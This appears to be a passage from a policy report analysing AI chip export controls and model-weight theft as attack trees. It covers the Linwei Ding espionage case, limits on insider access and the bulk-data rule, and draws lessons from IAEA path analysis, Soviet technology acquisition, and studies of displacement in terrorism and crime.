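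In practice, a Chinese company cannot use rented chips to train a model above the old threshold unless a supplier gets a licence or breaks the law. Under the 2025 rule, the company would have needed a second licence to take the finished weights home. Now it needs only the first, unless the Bureau attaches conditions to it.

### An engineer's files and Americans' data

In January 2026 a jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google software engineer, on 14 counts of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. The House Select Committee on the CCP calls it the first US conviction for economic espionage related to AI. Ding had taken more than 1,000 files about the supercomputing systems Google uses to train and run AI, while secretly serving as chief technology officer of an AI start-up in China.

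Files like these can save a company some of the work of designing chips and making thousands of them run together. But they contain no finished model, and the company still has to get the hardware and find engineers who can build the system. The verdict does not establish that anyone in China did so.

The prosecution stopped Ding but left the route open. According to prosecutors, he started copying files in May 2022, and the FBI arrested him in March 2024. By then, anything he had passed on could not be recovered. The conviction may deter other employees from trying, but how much is unknown.

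Companies can protect weights from insiders more easily than they can protect know-how. RAND explains that a model's design is small enough for an engineer to remember, and that many engineers need to know it to do their jobs. Few of them ever need to read the complete weights. Some of RAND's experts therefore wanted companies to cut access to the weights to the low tens of people, while others thought this unnecessary or unworkable. A simple calculation supports the stricter limit. If each person with access has an independent 0.1% chance per year of leaking the weights, the chance of at least one leak in a year is 63% with 1,000 people and 3% with 30.

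The Justice Department's rule on bulk data about Americans covers a different branch of the attack tree. It bans data brokers from selling such data to buyers in China and five other countries, and allows some other deals only under security requirements. The rule applies when the data involved within a year exceeds a set quantity, such as genetic data on 100 people, precise locations of 1,000 devices, or health or financial records of 10,000 people. It applies even if the seller has removed the names.

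The rule barely affects a company training a general language model. Such models learn mostly from text and code, which the rule does not restrict and which developers often scrape from public sources. Developers of medical or genetic models lose a legal source of data, but Chinese developers can use Chinese patients' records instead, so the rule at most slows them. The rule is a greater obstacle to an adversary that needs data about Americans in particular, such as an intelligence service looking for people to recruit. It has no substitute, so if it cannot buy the data legally, it has to steal them or find a seller willing to break the law.

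### What the case records leave out

All these cases became public because somebody noticed them and chose to disclose them. The most successful thefts are the least likely to be noticed or disclosed. RAND notes that most long-running intrusions by advanced groups go undetected for years. Many of the national security experts it consulted said that the vast majority of the best-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. If ten thefts of weights had occurred and each had a 10% chance of becoming public, there would be a 35% chance that the public had heard of none.

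Failed attempts are missing too, and this biases the record in the other direction. Take two invented laboratories:

| | Laboratory A | Laboratory B |
|---|---|---|
| Attempted thefts | 100 | 12 |
| Stopped | 90 | 2 |
| Successful | 10 | 10 |
| Successful and publicly known | 2 | 2 |

Case records cannot supply the pass rates that a fault tree needs. Two laboratories could each have two thefts in the news even if one stops 90% of attempts and the other stops 17%. Case records can show that a route exists, and RAND mostly used them for that purpose. It included an attack vector if it found a real example or if enough experts vouched for it.

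The distillation counts have a similar weakness. Anthropic has named four Chinese companies and published figures for them. Its models may attract more distillation than its rivals' models, or Anthropic may be better at detecting distillation or more willing to disclose it. Anthropic also competes with the companies it accuses. Its figures cover only accounts it identified as fraudulent, so they would not include a subsidiary that distils through a legitimate account.

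Prosecutions are even more selective, because prosecutors bring charges when they have evidence that will stand up in court and a defendant they can hope to arrest. Ding was in California, but an engineer who moved to China before anyone checked the logs might never appear in a court record.

The House Select Committee on the CCP wants Congress to fund a centre where AI companies would share information about attacks. If the companies also reported the attempts they had stopped, officials could start to estimate how often each barrier holds, though the estimates would leave out thefts that nobody noticed.

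## Evidence from nuclear, Cold War and aviation-security controls

AI chip controls are only four years old, and outsiders rarely learn how many attempts at smuggling or theft have failed. Nuclear, Cold War and aviation-security controls have longer records. Nuclear inspectors map the paths by which a state could get material for a bomb. Western intelligence services obtained the Soviet Union's own figures on the technology it took from the West, and economists have measured what terrorists did after airports installed metal detectors.

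### Paths to a bomb

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries without nuclear weapons do not turn civilian nuclear material into bombs. It used to plan inspections one facility at a time, and it missed Iraq's secret weapons programme, which came to light in the early 1990s. According to *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023), the agency increasingly plans around the wider situation in each state. NTI, a US nuclear-security non-profit, reports that the IAEA has developed such plans for 132 states.

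An important part of such a plan is acquisition path analysis, in which analysts list every plausible sequence of activities that would give the state weapons-usable material. The agency is still refining the method. *PATHFINDER* (Vincze, Mesojedec and colleagues, 2026) presents a software tool to support it.

Listner, Canty and colleagues turn the analysis into a mathematical model in *Quantifying Detection Probabilities for Proliferation Activities in Undeclared Facilities*. A state's options form a directed graph, in which each point is a form of nuclear material and each link is a process that leads to it. Each of the four kinds of link has a rough equivalent for AI chips.

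| Kind of link | Nuclear example | Nearest equivalent for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Diversion from a declared facility | Removing spent fuel from a store | Moving chips out of a permitted data centre |
| Misuse of a declared facility | Making weapons-grade uranium in a civilian plant | Training for a prohibited customer in a permitted data centre |
| Undeclared import | Buying stolen plutonium | Smuggling chips |
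| Processing in a hidden facility | Running a secret enrichment plant | Running a secret chip plant |

Experts grade each link from 0 (very attractive to the state) to 3 (very unattractive) for technical difficulty, time and cost. The average of the three grades is the link's weight, and a path's length is the sum of its links' weights. The software finds every path, because a state may prefer a longer one if inspectors neglect it.

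Success on path i is worth dᵢ = l₁/lᵢ to the state, where lᵢ is the length of that path and l₁ is the length of the shortest one. If inspectors miss the violation with probability βᵢ, and getting caught costs the state b, its expected payoff is

dᵢβᵢ − b(1 − βᵢ)

Leaving aside false alarms, a state that obeys the rules has a payoff of 0, so it has no incentive to cheat if the chance of detection is at least dᵢ/(dᵢ + b) on every path. The table shows this threshold for three paths with invented weights.

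| Path | Length | Value of success | Detection needed if b = 1 | Detection needed if b = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Divert spent fuel, then separate plutonium in secret | 1 + 2 = 3 | 1 | 50% | 20% |
| Divert natural uranium, then convert and enrich it in secret | 1 + 2 + 3 = 6 | 0.5 | 33% | 11% |
| Buy stolen plutonium | 3 | 1 | 50% | 20% |

The inspectors can watch the uranium path less closely than the other two, but they cannot ignore it. A harsher penalty reduces the detection they need on all three paths.

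The last row shows a weakness in the scale. A single-step path can never be longer than 3, even if almost nobody could complete it, so the model rates buying stolen plutonium as no harder than a fairly easy two-step path. An agency that relied on these lengths might spend too much on guarding against the purchase.

The model multiplies the chances of non-detection along a path, which again assumes that each step is detected independently. That assumption would fail if a state carried out the whole path at one hidden site, because inspectors who never found the site would miss every step.

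Listner and colleagues then treat the problem as a game, much as the interdiction models do, and look for a pair of strategies where neither side would gain by changing only its own. The inspectors' best strategy may be to choose at random among several sets of inspections. An analyst can repeat the calculation with different budgets to find the cheapest plan that makes compliance the state's best choice.

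The hardest number to find is the chance of detecting a hidden facility. Listner and colleagues call this an unsolved task and suggest four ways to approach it:

- **Analogy.** With every measure in place, inspectors miss about 10% of violations at declared facilities, so the analyst assumes the same for hidden ones. With half the measures, the chance of detection falls from 90% to 45%. Nobody can really check whether the assumption is right.
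- **Bayes' theorem.** The analyst estimates how likely each clue is with and without a secret programme. This also requires a starting probability that the state is cheating, which is politically awkward, since treating every state alike is unrealistic.
- **History.** The analyst divides the violations that inspectors missed by all known violations. There are few cases, and a violation that nobody ever discovered does not enter the count. *Nu Tools* (2021), a study of neutrino detectors in nuclear security, mentions documented cases in which states misused research reactors and IAEA safeguards did not detect it.
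- **Process.** The inspectors' own work has five stages, from planning to passing on the results, and a failure at any stage can lose the evidence. If each stage independently fails 10% of the time, the agency misses 41% of violations.

The IAEA's experience shows that officials can use path analysis to plan inspections across many countries, but not how much cheating the analysis has prevented. An agency that adopted the method for AI would have the most trouble with undisclosed data centres, for the same reason the IAEA has trouble with hidden plants.

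### Whether chips play the part of fissile material

Every nuclear weapon needs fissile material. Enriching uranium, separating plutonium and stealing either material are parallel routes to this common step. The IAEA's path analysis stops there and leaves out weapon design and assembly. According to *Nu Tools*, its inspectors mainly try to prevent the diversion of 8 kilograms of plutonium or 25 kilograms of highly enriched uranium.

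Computing power has a similar place in the attack tree for AI, since nobody can train or run a model without it. Nvidia's chips are only one source of computing power, and China's other source is Huawei. A control on Nvidia's chips therefore resembles a control on uranium enrichment, which leaves the plutonium route open.

Even for computing power as a whole, the comparison with fissile material is loose. Physics sets a lower limit on the material in a bomb, but the computing power needed for a given level of AI performance falls as methods improve, so a fixed threshold gradually becomes less meaningful. Skilled researchers can make up for a lack of some chips, but not for a lack of plutonium. A developer can also rent chips in another country or pay to use someone else's model, while fissile material cannot be used remotely.

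Some of the differences between plutonium and chips work against the smuggler. One theft of 8 kilograms of plutonium may be enough for a weapon, whereas a developer who needs 100,000 H100-equivalents has to get many shipments through, so a control that stops half of them still matters. Chips also lose most of their value within several years as better ones appear, while plutonium stays usable for far longer, so a state may need to acquire it only once.

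Chips are therefore most like fissile material when a country wants to keep training frontier models over many years. The comparison is weak for a criminal group that wants to run one published model.

### What the Soviet Union took, and how

The fullest public account of Soviet technology collection is the Office of the Secretary of Defense's *Soviet Acquisition of Militarily Significant Western Technology* (1985). The report names no author, but in a covering note, since released as *Letter to (Sanitized) from Robert M. Gates*, the CIA's Robert Gates hinted that it came from his agency. The report's figures appear to come from Soviet records. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *How the Secrets Moved East* describes the secrets that Vladimir Vetrov, a Soviet source code-named Farewell, gave the West.

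The Soviet Union ran two programmes. In one, the Military Industrial Commission (VPK) took requests from weapons designers for particular documents and equipment, and assigned them to collectors. The collectors fully met more than 3,500 requests between 1976 and 1980. Soviet officials judged 5% to 10% of these to be the most significant.

| Collector | Share of all requests met | Share of the most significant |
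|---|---|---|
| KGB, military intelligence and allied services | 60–70% | About 90% |
| Scientific and academic bodies | About 20% | About 5% |

The Ministry of Foreign Trade met about 15% of all requests. The shares overlap because several agencies sometimes worked on the same one.

These figures describe who collected something, so they don't measure the shares of covert, open and commercial collection. For example, KGB officers also attended scientific conferences, and intelligence officers worked under cover inside the trade ministry. Other figures in the report come closer to measuring the method of collection. About 90% of the roughly 100,000 documents that the Soviets acquired each year were unclassified, though 10% to 20% of those were subject to company, export or other restrictions. About 76% of the most significant acquisitions were probably under some form of control.

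So although most of the documents came from open sources, controlled sources supplied most of the important material. This agrees with the CIA's *Soviet Acquisitions of Western Technology and Its National Security Implications* (1982), which attributes the overwhelming share of militarily significant technology to clandestine collection and illegal trade. Counts of distillation traffic are similarly hard to interpret, because volume does not measure importance.

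The collectors met about a third of the VPK's requests each year, fully or in part. The report treats the other two thirds as a sign that Western security had some effect. But Moscow could repeat unmet requests. If each had an independent one-in-three chance of being met every year, collectors would meet 70% of the original requests within three years and 87% within five. The true figures were probably lower, because the remaining requests would be the harder ones.

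The second programme sought manufacturing equipment in bulk. The Soviets acquired more than 2,500 major pieces of Western equipment for making microelectronics between the early 1970s and the early 1980s, and the report identifies over 300 firms in more than 30 countries that took part in diversions. According to the report, this equipment accounted for most of the progress that cut the Western lead in microelectronics from 10–12 years to 4–6 years. The figures establish that equipment got past export controls, but they don't establish that the controls failed, because nobody can say how far the lead would have shrunk without them.

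Western restrictions on silicon sales to the Soviet Union resemble the recent changes in chip rules. Before 1980 the Soviet Union bought hundreds of tons of electronics-grade silicon legally. After the restrictions, it kept getting silicon through illegal diversion. The report gives no quantities for the later period, so it is evidence that diversion replaced legal purchases, but not of how much it replaced.

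The Pentagon also published the report to support its argument for tighter controls, and Soviet managers had their own reasons to exaggerate how much money the acquisitions saved. The ranking of requests by importance is probably more reliable than the reported savings, because the VPK needed the ranking to set priorities.

Equipment mattered so much because it let Soviet factories produce for themselves. In a study of export controls, the National Academies trace the term "keystone equipment" to a 1976 Pentagon advisory report, which used it for machines needed to make other products. Chipmaking tools fill the same role in the attack tree today. The Soviet record suggests that controls on these tools need to cover used machines and small dealers as well as the main manufacturers.

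### The foreign availability test

A US control does little if the buyer can get the same thing elsewhere. The Export Administration Act of 1979 required the Commerce Department to take this into account, and later regulations set out four conditions for "foreign availability":

- the target country can actually get the item, from its own factories or from another country
- the source is outside the United States
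- the quality is comparable
- there is enough of it to make the US control ineffective

If an item met all four, the law generally called for the government to lift the control or grant the licence. The president could keep the control on national security grounds, and the government was then supposed to negotiate with the countries that supplied the alternative.

In attack-tree terms, the test is whether a parallel route already exists and has enough capacity. Negotiation can close that route. During the Cold War, the United States, Japan and most NATO countries coordinated their controls through a committee called COCOM. About 40% of the most significant Soviet acquisitions originated outside the United States, so American controls alone would have missed a large part of the tree.

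The test's result depends on the Nvidia chip. Huawei's Ascend 950 has more than three times the computing power of an H20. By that measure, which ignores memory bandwidth, China already has an alternative to the H20. China has no comparable alternative to the B300.

A yes-or-no finding on foreign availability can still mislead. Huawei's output depends partly on foreign memory, which is also subject to US export controls, so the alternative route depends on other parts of the tree. Lifting the control on the H20 because Huawei's chips exist would make little sense if the memory control were about to reduce their supply. The test also covers only current availability, and a control can give foreign companies a reason to develop substitutes, so a finding of no foreign availability today may not hold in five years.

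### Metal detectors and other attacks

US airports began screening passengers with metal detectors on 5 January 1973, and airports elsewhere soon followed. The detectors added a barrier to one route terrorists could use to take hostages, but not to the others.

Enders and Sandler (1993), in *The Effectiveness of Antiterrorism Policies*, studied the effects with quarterly data for 1968 to 1988. They used a vector autoregression, a set of equations that predicts the number of each type of attack from recent numbers of all types. They then estimated how far each series shifted when a policy began. This lets an analyst see whether one kind of attack rises as another falls. Sandler (2003), in *Collective Action and Transnational Terrorism*, gives the sizes of the shifts:

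| Type of attack | Change per quarter |
|---|---|
| Skyjackings | 14 fewer |
| Other hostage incidents | Almost 12 more |
| Assassinations | 7 more |

Taken literally, the estimates imply that about 19 new attacks replaced 14 skyjackings, so displacement was more than complete. Enders and Sandler found a similar pattern at US embassies, where stronger buildings reduced sieges but led in the long run to more assassinations. Sandler attributes the increase to attacks on diplomats and soldiers outside the protected compounds.

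The exact rate of replacement is less certain than its direction. Transnational terrorism was growing anyway, from an average of about 290 incidents a year in 1968 to 1972 to about 400 in 1973 to 1977, according to US State Department figures that Sandler reproduces. Enders and Sandler's equations account for earlier levels of violence, but they rely on one worldwide record with no comparison group, so they cannot fully separate the effect of metal detectors from the effects of other changes in 1973.

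Dugan, LaFree and Piquero (2005), in *Testing a Rational Choice Model of Airline Hijackings*, collected data on 1,101 attempted hijackings from 1931 to 2003, with especially complete information on 828 of them, and estimated how policies changed the time between attempts. Metal detectors and police at checkpoints made new attempts less likely. But when they separated hijackers by motive, the policies significantly reduced only non-terrorist hijackings.

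Someone who hijacks a plane for ransom or a trip to Cuba is unlikely to assassinate a diplomat instead. If such hijackers account for most of the fall in hijackings, something else must explain at least part of the rise in assassinations. But terrorist hijackings are rarer, so Dugan and colleagues could have missed a modest effect on them.

Their study also gives a good example of a control on a common step. Fewer hijackers tried to divert planes to Cuba after Cuba made hijacking a crime. All these hijackers needed to land there safely, whatever airport they started from and whatever weapon they carried.

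Sandler argues that policies which reduce terrorists' resources are especially effective because they should reduce every type of attack. Cutting resources works like controlling a step that every route shares, but the effect lasts only if the adversary cannot rebuild. He cites a study of Israeli retaliatory raids in which terrorism returned to its old average within nine months. A cut in China's supply of chips would last only until other suppliers or domestic factories replaced the lost chips.

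### Why crime studies find less displacement

Criminologists have looked for displacement far more often than terrorism researchers have, and they usually find less of it. Guerette and Bowers (2009), in *Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits*, reviewed 102 evaluations of measures that make particular crimes harder, such as better locks or street lighting. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *The Evidence on Displacement* breaks down their results by what the offender might change. Diffusion of benefits means that crime also falls in places or categories the measure did not cover.

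| What might change | Times researchers checked | Found displacement | Found that benefits spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place | 272 | 23% | 37% |
| Type of crime | 140 | 26% | 16% |
| Target | 80 | 33% | 24% |
| Method | 49 | 22% | 12% |
| Time | 31 | 36% | 16% |
| All | 572 | 26% | 27% |

The 26% is the share of checks that found any displacement, not the share of crime that moved, so it is not directly comparable with Enders and Sandler's numbers. Guerette and Bowers had 13 studies with suitable data on places to estimate how much crime moved. Where crime moved, the increase elsewhere was on average smaller than the reduction the measure achieved.

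Most crime studies compare a treated area with its neighbours over a short period, so they can miss offenders who go further away or switch to a crime that victims seldom report. Enders and Sandler instead looked for switches between types of attack worldwide. This detects distant displacement, but a general rise in violence can look like displacement. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Appendix A* also warns that many of the crime evaluations had weak designs and that reviewers recorded only whether the evidence was consistent with displacement.

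The offenders also differ. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing expects more displacement when offenders are highly motivated, want money and know of other opportunities nearby. A casual shoplifter who meets better security may stop stealing. A terrorist organisation has a lasting political goal, time to plan and members with different skills, so it is more likely to look for another method.

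Terrorists do not always switch targets when security tightens. Hsu, Vásquez and McDowall (2018), in *A Time-Series Analysis of Terrorism*, tested whether tighter security inside the United States after September 2001 pushed attacks onto American targets abroad, and found no support for this. Attacks abroad may have been a poor substitute, or the wider campaign against terrorist groups may have made attacks harder in both places.

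A large Chinese AI developer is closer to the terrorist organisation than to the shoplifter in that it has a lasting goal, has plenty of money and already knows how to rent chips or buy Huawei's. The crime studies are therefore weak evidence that such a company would give up after losing one route. Most of them also tested whether crime moved to nearby places, while the main worry with chips is a change of method, which researchers tested only 49 times.

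The crime studies are a better guide to the sellers and landlords these developers depend on. A data-centre owner with other possible tenants can drop Chinese customers and stay in business. Offenders who are unsure how far a crackdown reaches sometimes avoid places it does not cover. Similarly, some Nvidia sellers avoided even small Chinese tenants after the November 2026 rule. That caution may fade once the sellers learn where officials enforce the rule.
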